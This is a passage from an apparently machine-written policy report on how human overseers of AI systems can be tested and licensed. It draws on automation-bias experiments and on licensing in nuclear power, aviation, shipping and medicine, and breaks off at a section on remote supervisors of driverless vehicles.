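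The committee could reply that this is the proper subject of a product standard. A supplier with 300 customers can't examine all of its customers' caseworkers, and a well-designed alert helps even a mediocre overseer. The committee also has experience writing about competence. The working group drafting the oversight standard also produced the draft for AI ethicists, which, ETUC reports, sorts their competencies into knowledge, skills and attitudes for each activity.

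But a standard for providers could do more for the deployer's staff without making the provider responsible for them. It could require every high-risk system to come with a set of realistic test errors, like the Spanish forced error mode, and the scores that trained users achieved during development. The benefits office would still choose and examine its own caseworkers, but it would have a suitable test. If its caseworkers caught half as many errors as the provider's test group, an authority could ask why.

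## How well trained people supervise AI

Researchers have given tests of this kind to doctors, recruiters and bank staff. Trained professionals often do worse when an AI system's advice is wrong, and in some experiments they also reject a lot of advice that would have helped them. Both effects vary so much between tasks that an office can't estimate its own caseworkers' performance from somebody else's experiment.

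### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well a person can tell a signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is an error by the AI system. The overseer's hit rate is the share of wrong outputs they challenge, and their false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they challenge.

Suppose the city's benefits office receives 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 (1 per cent) are wrong. Caseworkers with a hit rate of 70 per cent catch 70 errors and miss 30. If their false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, they also challenge 495 of the 9,900 correct recommendations. Only about one in eight of their 565 challenges is justified.

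The value of this work depends on what the office does with a challenge. If a second caseworker checks each one against the file, the false alarms lead to 495 unnecessary checks. If a challenge automatically reverses the recommendation, the office ends up with 525 wrong decisions (30 missed errors and 495 false alarms), compared with 100 with no review. That kind of review would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least seven times as much harm as a false alarm, because the caseworkers raise about seven false alarms for every error they catch.

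The two rates can also be used to measure a caseworker's ability separately from their readiness to object. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent give 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.17. The table shows three caseworkers with this same ability who differ only in how suspicious a recommendation has to look before they challenge it.

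| Caseworker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 44% | 1% | 44 | 56 | 99 |
| In between | 70% | 5% | 70 | 30 | 495 |
| Quick to object | 91% | 20% | 91 | 9 | 1,980 |

A manager who looked only at hit rates would call the third caseworker the most competent, although she is no better than the others at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

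Rare errors tend to push people towards the first row. A caseworker who has learned that 99 recommendations in 100 are correct has good reason to want strong evidence before objecting. She may also stop looking closely. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that more accurate AI gives people less incentive to make an effort, so improving the AI can make the combined performance worse. Most experiments make errors common, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. Their results therefore probably overstate how well people supervise AI when errors are rare.

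### Physicians who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one of the most direct tests of training, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

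The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received the model's normal recommendations. The other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given the faulty version. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice. If these averages cover all six cases and the faulty advice lowered performance mainly in the three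 cases where it was wrong, the loss in those three was about twice the average loss.

The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to errors in their own field after 20 hours of instruction, including practice in criticising AI output. The course may still have helped, because every participant had taken it, so the trial couldn't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

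The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than without AI advice.

But good advice can help a great deal. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 58 physicians with AI training worked through up to six cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4 per cent, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources. Both groups took about the same time. However, the model by itself scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Some of these physicians must have rejected or failed to use good advice,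 which corresponds to a false alarm in the benefits example.

People also find it hard to judge afterwards whether AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* covers 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and declined for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so the ratings reflected whether the AI had changed a student's mind but didn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. An employer would therefore learn very little about a course's effectiveness by asking staff whether they now use AI well.

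### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

The Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in Italy and Germany, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking to choose between applicants for a job or a loan.

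The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used their results to train two kinds of AI system: a "generic" kind that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and a "fair" kind that ignored both. Each professional then saw twelve pairs of applicants, with either a fair system's grades, a generic system's grades or no AI, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

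The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women, so human oversight did not remove the system's bias.

Even when a system clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed aversion to algorithms and not automation bias. The more serious problem for an overseer is that participants did not aim their overrides at the biased system. They overrode partly to suit their own preferences and still passed on much of the discrimination.

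The researchers had also warned everyone who used the generic system that it included gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. In follow-up interviews, some participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

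An American hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), found much stronger deference. People chose candidates of all racial groups equally often without AI or with an unbiased system. When the system favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The study had 528 participants and covered 16 occupations, from systems analyst to housekeeper, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The European study used different participants, jobs and ways of presenting the advice, and any of these could explain the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. A bank could not use either figure to predict how its own loan officers would behave.

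### Does relying on AI wear away the skill to check it?

Overseers usually learned to recognise errors by doing the work without AI. If that skill fades once a system does most of the work, a person who was competent when appointed may not be two years later.

Evidence on this comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A Polish study published in 2025 compared 1,443 procedures that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and some after it became routine. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, because comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients.

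A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

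| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp were 5 per cent lower after the AI phase than before it, with a confidence interval from 18 per cent lower to 11 per cent higher. The Polish decline works out at about 27 per cent lower odds, which is outside that range.

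The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out loss of skill. Each doctor performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, which may be too few for a skill to fade, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer afterwards. The two studies also counted slightly different growths. An employer can reasonably treat loss of skill as possible and check for it, for example by having caseworkers decide some files without the system's recommendation.

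### The case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without making them safer. For example, a city can buy a poor benefits system, name its caseworkers as the safeguard and blame them when a family wrongly loses its income. Green proposes that, before adopting a system, an agency should have to show that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit both claims to public review.

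The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar point in the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). It lists twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken:

- about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person in unusual cases
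- about people and systems together: that automation doesn't influence human judgement; that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; that operators have the authority to decide; that a person and a machine do better together; that operators have suitable means to override; that transparency and explanations improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a system's defects
- about people: that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that fit the role

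Working conditions can prevent even a highly competent overseer from supervising AI well. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and unclear instructions, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because management had set volume targets. Testing staff skills would not have revealed either problem, so an authority also has to examine workloads, targets and how managers respond to overrides.

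The AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias addresses part of the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat the requirement as a duty to print a notice. They argue that the notice has to work, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They would also extend the duty to deployers as far as deployers control the causes of the bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports their doubts about notices, since its participants read a clear warning and still followed the biased system as often as the fair one.

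One wrong approval would be weak evidence of bias in court, because the caseworker may have misread the file or lacked the relevant knowledge. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as approvals made within seconds. They also point out that a nervous provider could design its system to encourage doubt. This might only make a reluctant caseworker quick to object, which would harm people whose correct decisions she then delays or reverses.

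### What seems to help

Some designs improve on these results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

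The cues probably helped because they showed physicians where to look, which a general warning can't do. But some of the improvement may have come from getting a second opinion from three other models. The cues would also be less useful for errors that all the models share. The interval is wide enough that the effect could be very small.

Explanations have a weaker record. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations significantly reduced accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. The supplier of the benefits system might therefore do more good by linking each recommendation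 to the original record, such as the dated letter with the claimant's address, than by adding a well-written explanation.

Another common proposal is to slow people down. Laux and Ruschemeier mention it among the measures that American scholars have suggested against racial and gender bias in court, but note that automation bias is mainly a problem of attention. More time alone is not enough, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still did worse with faulty advice. It could make a larger difference for a caseworker who has only two minutes.

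Planted errors are useful for measuring how well people detect mistakes, and the Spanish authority's forced error mode would give deployers a way to use them. The two trials with faulty advice used planted errors only to measure performance, so they don't show whether practising on such errors makes people better at finding real ones.

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The trial measured how people and AI performed together on real patients, which is close to what Green demands before an agency relies on oversight.

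### Would it be safer to remove the person?

An agency might respond to such uneven oversight by letting the system decide alone. In the benefits example, removing the caseworkers would save money and prevent 495 false alarms. But all 100 wrong recommendations would take effect, including the 70 that the caseworkers would have caught, and the families in those cases would be harmed.

Whether a person should review an AI system's output depends on the task. The language model that outscored the physicians using it had complete written cases to work from. In practice, a patient may leave out a symptom, or a benefits file may be missing an important letter. A person can ask about the missing information, but a system that sees only the file can't. On the other hand, when a system is very accurate and its mistakes are easy to reverse, a reviewer who raises seven false alarms for every real error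 caught may well do more harm than good. To compare results with and without review, an agency needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they raise false alarms, not just that they attended a course.

Green's objection still holds for systems that a city should not use at all. A skilled caseworker can correct individual errors in a benefits system, but she cannot make the system legitimate if the law does not allow the city to judge people on the data the system uses.

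### What a competence rule should ask for

Attending a course is weak evidence of competence. It shows that someone received information, but the physicians in the Pakistani trial had also received a lot of it. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the AI Act's oversight regime has the same problem, because outsiders can see that a firm has assigned and trained someone, but this is a poor indicator of whether that person can catch errors. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the experiments support the point.

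Measuring how well supervisors detect errors provides stronger evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", though they expect legislators and standards bodies to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias could cover some of this testing if deployers can see providers' results.

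The experiments also suggest how to design such a measurement. It should record false alarms as well as hits, since otherwise a caseworker could pass by objecting to everything. Wrong outputs should be rare, and the time per case should match the normal workload. Some cases should come without AI advice, to provide a comparison and to show whether a caseworker's own skill is declining. Caseworkers should learn their results, since the recruiters and lenders in the European experiment said they lacked such feedback. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) likewise recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The right pass mark depends on the domain and on the harm each kind of mistake does.

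This method works only when someone knows the right answer. People can readily agree that an address is outdated, but fairness is often harder to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system whose provider promises that it will select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, which breaks the promise. The employer might still judge the selection fair after reading the applications, and a court applying discrimination law might disagree with both the provider and the employer. In such cases, an examiner can test whether the overseer notices the disparity, investigates it and refers it to someone with the power to act, but can't mark the final judgement as right or wrong.

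## Licensed operators in nuclear power, aviation, shipping and medicine

Some industries have tested operators on realistic failures for decades, with an outside authority making the final decision on who passes. Nuclear power in the United States is probably the strictest example. With a few exceptions, such as trainees under direction, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety authority, may handle a reactor's controls.

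### How a reactor operator gets a licence

The federal regulation *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (eCFR, as of July 2026) sets the requirements for operators, who handle the controls, and senior operators, who can also direct other operators.

An applicant's employer has to request the examination, certify that the applicant has completed the plant's training and show that it needs another operator. The applicant must also have performed at least five significant control manipulations that affect the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or shrink), either at the plant or on a simulator that copies it.

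A physician examines each applicant and re-examines licensed operators every two years. The NRC must determine that the person's health will not impair their work or cause errors that endanger the public. It can issue a licence with conditions for some medical problems instead of refusing one.

The written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. One of them is the plant's control and safety systems, including how they fail. Senior operators have seven more subjects, such as choosing the right procedure in an emergency. NUREG-1021, the NRC's examination manual, sets the pass mark at 80 per cent. The plant may write and mark the examination itself, but the NRC must approve the questions first.

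The plant derives much of this content through what the NRC calls a systems approach to training. It analyses the tasks in the job, turns them into learning objectives, designs the training around these, evaluates the trainees, and revises the training according to how people perform at work. An office that sends its staff on a supplier's two-day course usually skips the initial analysis and the later revision.

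Applicants also take an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant and usually a simulator session. The test samples 13 kinds of task. Applicants may have to recognise an alarm and respond to it, control the plant in an emergency, or show that they can work as part of a control-room team.

The simulator is usually a replica of the plant's own control room. ANSI/ANS-3.5, a standard from the American Nuclear Society, specifies how closely it must match the plant. Part 55 does not name this standard, but NRC guidance endorses it. Part 55 requires the simulator to respond as the plant would, both in normal operation and in the accidents the simulator is designed to reproduce. If applicants use it for their five control manipulations, it must also model the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The plant must test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies.

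Serious failures are too rare for operators, or for people who supervise AI, to learn from them on the job. Regular practice addresses this problem. A nuclear operator may never see a major coolant leak in a whole career, but can practise for one every year.

An applicant who fails can try again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

### How an operator keeps or loses it

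The licence is valid for one plant and for specified controls there. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

Operators also requalify continuously, in cycles of no more than two years. They take a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. In the standard programme, they practise some events annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity. The malfunction exercise resembles an AI overseer's task, since the operator has to recognise that the automation is wrong and take over.

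The plant keeps the examinations, the operator's answers and the results until the licence is renewed, so a decision can be checked years later.

A licence expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company or no longer needs the licence. The NRC can suspend or revoke it, even if no accident has occurred, for a false statement in the application, a refusal to take a drug test, or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation.

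It is hard to say how much of the industry's safety is due to licensing, because reactors also have automatic protection systems and several physical barriers. But the NRC can at least find out whether a particular person was able to control a particular plant in last year's test, while nobody could find out the equivalent for most AI overseers.

### Reactors that can do without human action

The NRC's newer rules show when a regulator might relax these requirements. Part 53, for advanced reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. It divides plants into those that depend on people to limit the consequences of an accident and those that don't. Plants that depend on people must still have individually licensed operators and senior operators, under eCFR's *§ 53.760 Operator licensing*.

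To qualify for the other group, a plant must meet the criteria in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. It must stay within its safety limits without any human action to mitigate an accident. Credible human mistakes must not be able to disable its safety features, and those features must not need manual operation when equipment fails. A developer might meet these criteria with a reactor that cools itself by natural circulation.

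Operators at such a plant receive a general licence. Under eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*, the NRC issues it to anyone whose job may involve the controls, so nobody has to apply. The plant must still train and examine its operators, and eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets out how.

| | Individual licence, Part 55 | General licence, Part 53 |
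|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A person who applies and passes | Anyone employed in the job |
| Who examines | The NRC, or the plant with NRC approval of the examination | The plant, under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Medical fitness | Examination every two years | Fitness-for-duty rules |
| Recent practice | 56 or 60 hours a quarter | Plant's own programme, no fixed hours |
| Re-examination | Written test each cycle, operating test every year | At an interval set in the approved programme |
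| End of licence | After six years or on leaving | On leaving the job |

The plant must let the NRC attend examinations and must take anyone who fails requalification off duty until they have retrained and passed. CustomsMobile's *§ 53.805 Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* also requires the plant to send the NRC a list of its operators every year. The same provision requires these operators to be able to interpret plant data, evaluate emergency conditions and shut the reactor down, even though the safety case does not rely on them.

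Licensed nuclear operators also keep some authority. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* lets a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency only if a senior or generally licensed operator approves. It lets an automated control system replace the operator in a more routine decision, rejecting unsafe requests when a plant adjusts its output to grid demand. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) notes that Part 53 also lets companies tailor the number of licensed operators to their own analyses, which would have required an exemption under the older rules.

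The NRC stops examining each operator individually only after the developer has shown that the plant is safe without human action. Providers of AI systems, by contrast, often cite human oversight because the system isn't reliable enough alone. If the supplier of a benefits system counts on caseworkers to catch its wrong recommendations, the system is comparable to the reactors that depend on people, whose operators the NRC requires to hold personal licences.

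An AI provider would also find it harder to leave that group. Physicists can calculate how a reactor core cools when the pumps stop, but a learned system has no comparable property that would guarantee a safe result. Its provider can sometimes limit the harm, though, by restricting what the system can do.

Another proposal, Part 57, would cover microreactors, which are small enough to build and fuel in a factory. According to NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, companies could apply to run these reactors remotely or autonomously, and design their own fitness-for-duty programmes where safety does not depend on the operator. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The section list in the Federal Register (2026) still includes separate licensing and medical rules for plants that depend on their operators.

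Part 57 was apparently not final in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under Executive Order 14300, which also prompted Part 57. The order directs the NRC to license reactors faster, so Part 57 is weaker evidence than Part 53 of what safety experts would choose if speed were not a priority.

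### Pilots and drone crews

Airline pilots need a general licence and a type rating for each type of large or jet aircraft they fly. Under EU rules, a type rating lasts a year, and the pilot renews it by passing a proficiency check, usually in a simulator. Airlines must also check their pilots every six months. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days in that type of aircraft or its simulator.

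When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, regulators decide whether pilots need a new rating, training on the differences, or only a written notice, and they can decide wrongly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let pilots with a rating for the previous Boeing 737 fly the 737 MAX after computer-based training. It did not require simulator sessions until November 2020, after two crashes involving the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software. Before that, pilots held valid type ratings for an aircraft whose behaviour they did not fully know.

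#### The FAA's proposal for drones

The FAA has proposed not requiring personal certificates, including pilot certificates, for the people in charge of drones that fly beyond their sight. Its draft rule, Part 108, uses "operator" to mean the company that flies the drones and would create two jobs within it. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and for ensuring that staff are properly trained, while flight coordinators would oversee the flights directly and intervene if necessary.

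Anyone who flies a small drone commercially within sight now has to pass a knowledge test. The FAA's proposal would remove the federal examination for people whose drones fly much farther away. The agency expects these drones to be highly automated and would hold the company responsible instead. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes this as a radical shift from "individual pilot licensing" to recurrent training for each role. According to DLA Piper (2025), companies would have to develop training programmes, keep detailed records and ensure that staff are qualified and fit for duty, and some staff would need security vetting. Supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise, according to Pilot Institute. This resembles the flexible competence clause in ISO/IEC 42001.

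Some drone pilots want to keep a personal licence for part of this work. An article on DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, proposes a separate route for low-risk flights that a person controls manually or programmes in advance, with a certificated pilot responsible for each one. Their argument has some merit, although licensed pilots would clearly benefit from such a rule. A flight coordinator's duty to intervene suggests that safety still depends partly on a person, and where that is the case the NRC examines each operator individually.

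The strength of the FAA's approach will depend on how carefully it reviews each company's training. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, also found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December 2026. The FAA missed an earlier deadline of 2 April, set by an executive order.

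#### European guidance on AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with AI mainly by examining the system. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, it also asks applicants to identify the new skills users will need, assess whether users might lose existing ones, and address both through training. The AI Act has no such provision on loss of skill.

In November 2025 EASA published its first rule proposal on trustworthy AI, a general framework that covers system assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation. The framework does not create an AI rating that pilots or air traffic controllers would have to hold.

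### Seafarers on ships and ashore

Under the international convention on seafarers' training, known as STCW, an officer's certificate is narrower than a licence for a whole profession but broader than a licence for one machine. It covers a function, such as being in charge of a navigational watch, and often a size of ship, but not a particular make of equipment. If an officer who learned to use electronic charts on one manufacturer's display joins a ship with another's, the shipping company has to familiarise them with it.

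The tables in the STCW Code would be a useful model for AI standards. For each competence, they list what an officer has to know, how the officer can demonstrate it, and the criteria an examiner uses to judge the result. An officer might demonstrate voyage planning in a simulator, for example. But many criteria are qualitative, such as interpreting chart information correctly, so national authorities and their examiners still have to decide how many mistakes to allow.

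Ship's officers must show every five years that they are medically fit and still competent. Twelve months of service at sea during that period is usually enough to show competence. This assumes that someone who has recently done the job can still do it, which is reasonable for steering a ship but less so for watching a system that seldom fails, because the officer may not have faced a serious fault in those twelve months.

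The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships, whose crews may not be on board. Its working group agreed that every such ship needs a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. That settles who has authority, but not what a remote operator should be able to do after months of watching screens, a question that also arises for remote supervisors of driverless vehicles. Training was among the issues still open in mid-2025. Under the timetable the IMO agreed that June, a voluntary code was due for adoption in May 2026, and a mandatory one would enter into force in January 2032.

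### Doctors, whose licence covers the profession

A medical licence lets a doctor practise medicine and does not list the machines the doctor may use. It therefore stays valid when a hospital replaces its equipment, but it is poor evidence that the doctor can use a given AI system safely, as the Pakistani trial suggested.

Hospitals fill part of the gap by deciding which procedures each doctor may perform there. A surgeon who wants to operate with a robot typically has to complete training and a number of supervised operations first. Each hospital sets its own requirements, so they can differ even for the same robot.

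Mammography in the United States is an exception. Federal rules require doctors who interpret breast X-rays to read at least 960 examinations every two years, and to have eight hours of training before they independently read images from a new type of mammography, such as a three-dimensional scan. The rules define these types by how the machine produces the image, so software that marks suspicious areas on an existing image would not normally require this training, even if it changed the doctor's work much more than a new scanner did.

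Professional bodies have begun to address AI directly. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals train staff for their roles and monitor the quality of AI systems after installation. The same year, four American societies for radiology, imaging informatics and medical physics published a joint syllabus that describes different competencies for people who use AI, buy it, advise on its development or build it.

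Both documents are sensible, but neither is a licence and neither requires a test on a particular system. The radiology syllabus is probably more useful for an AI standard because it starts from what each person does. A hospital could add the known errors of its own system to the syllabus and test radiologists on them.

### China's graded examinations for AI jobs

China has national occupational standards and examinations for some AI jobs. Its labour ministry recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation in 2020 and published a skill standard for it in 2021. The job includes managing data, setting parameters, and testing and tracking how a product performs in use. The standard has separate specialisms for data labelling and algorithm testing.

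There are five levels, from junior worker to senior technician. For each level, candidates need the required work experience or training, then take theory and practical examinations with a pass mark of 60 out of 100. For the top two levels, a panel also reviews their work and questions them about it. A separate standard for AI engineers has three levels.

These certificates are not licences, and they are mostly for people who prepare and test AI systems. The part on performance testing would help a caseworker who reviews a system's recommendations, but the caseworker could pass without deciding a benefits claim.

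Still, the standards show that a public authority can define AI work well enough to test people on it without tying the test to one product. Levels could also help with oversight. For example, a new caseworker might review individual recommendations, while only a senior one could decide to suspend the system.

National standards become outdated. The one for AI trainers appeared a year before ChatGPT's public release. In 2024 the ministry added an occupation for people who apply generative AI, but it can hardly rewrite its examinations every time a supplier releases a new model.

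### What these systems have in common

The requirements in the four industries and the Chinese standards combine a fairly small number of elements. Some would work equally well for a machine that changes every month, but others assume that the machine still behaves as it did in the test.

| Element | Example | Does it need a stable machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined tasks | NRC job analysis, STCW tables | Partly, since new functions create new tasks |
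| Fitness for duty | Medical examination of reactor operators every two years | No |
| Knowledge of the field | Reactor physics, navigation, medicine | No |
| Knowledge of the particular machine | Failure modes of a plant's safety systems | Yes |
| Practical test with failures | Simulated loss of coolant | Yes |
| Limit on what the licence covers | One plant or one aircraft type | Yes |
| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Yes, if practice on an old version is to count |
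| Re-examination at fixed intervals | Annual operating test | Yes, between one test and the next |
| Training on changes | Differences training for pilots | No, but somebody has to know what changed |
| Outside check | NRC approval of examinations | No |
| Authority to intervene | Shutting down a reactor, master of an autonomous ship | No |
| Records and withdrawal | Stored answers, suspension of a licence | No |

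The licensing elements that don't depend on the machine staying the same are mostly about the person and the institution. A standards committee could adopt them for AI overseers with few changes. A city could already keep its caseworkers' test results, let an outsider check the test and give the caseworkers the authority to stop the benefits system, however often the supplier updates the model.

The others are harder to transfer, and they include those that best demonstrate competence. Without a practical test on the system in use, an employer mostly knows that its staff are healthy, educated and authorised.

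### Machines that change every few months

Long licensing cycles can work in nuclear power because reactors change slowly. Most American reactors have been running for more than 40 years, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), and NRC rules govern changes to their design. Under the 2009 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5, a plant generally has up to 24 months to copy a relevant modification into its simulator.

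If the supplier of the benefits system replaced its model every four months, caseworkers on a two-year cycle would use six versions between full examinations. Even with a test every year, they would work with two versions they had never been tested on. A rule on recent practice would have the same weakness, because a caseworker could complete 60 hours in a quarter but spend 50 of them with the old model.

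Licensing can still be useful for AI that changes often, because a change is only a problem if it affects what the supervisor has to notice. Airliners receive software updates without every pilot needing a new type rating. Refueling also changes a reactor, but engineers can calculate how the new fuel will behave and update the simulator.

The supplier of a learned model has to test it to find out whether an update changes its errors. It could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 stored claims. Both might get 10 wrong, an accuracy of 99 per cent, but have only two of those errors in common. The supplier could truthfully report that accuracy was unchanged, even though eight of the new version's errors would be unfamiliar to caseworkers. A rule that required retesting caseworkers only when accuracy fell would miss this change. It would be better to retest them when the pattern of errors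 changes, and to keep the annual test as a minimum.

An accurate simulator is easier to build for an AI system than for a nuclear reactor. A replica control room is expensive, and its model of the reactor is only approximate. An AI supplier can run a copy of the actual system on stored cases, and the copy behaves exactly like the product if it has the same settings and data. The remaining difficulty is finding enough realistic cases for which someone knows the right answer.

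The jobs also differ in how easily people can notice errors. Control room operators learn of many failures from alarms and instruments, then follow written procedures to respond. A wrong benefits recommendation from an AI system looks much like a correct one and triggers no alarm. An examination for AI overseers should therefore give more weight to noticing errors than to following the right steps afterwards.

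The consequences of unnecessary interventions also differ. Shutting down a healthy reactor is expensive, but it usually leaves the plant in a safe condition, so a regulator can tolerate operators who are quick to stop it. Wrongly stopping benefits harms families immediately, so a committee that borrowed the NRC's methods for testing people on rare failures would have to add its own limit on false alarms.

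## Remote supervisors of driverless vehicles

Stopping a driverless car isn't always safe, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or be in the path of a lorry. The remote supervisor who helps the car move again may be hundreds of kilometres away and responsible for dozens of other cars. Regulators have written more detailed rules for these supervisors than for most other supervisors of AI, but they disagree about how demanding the job is.

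### Four jobs

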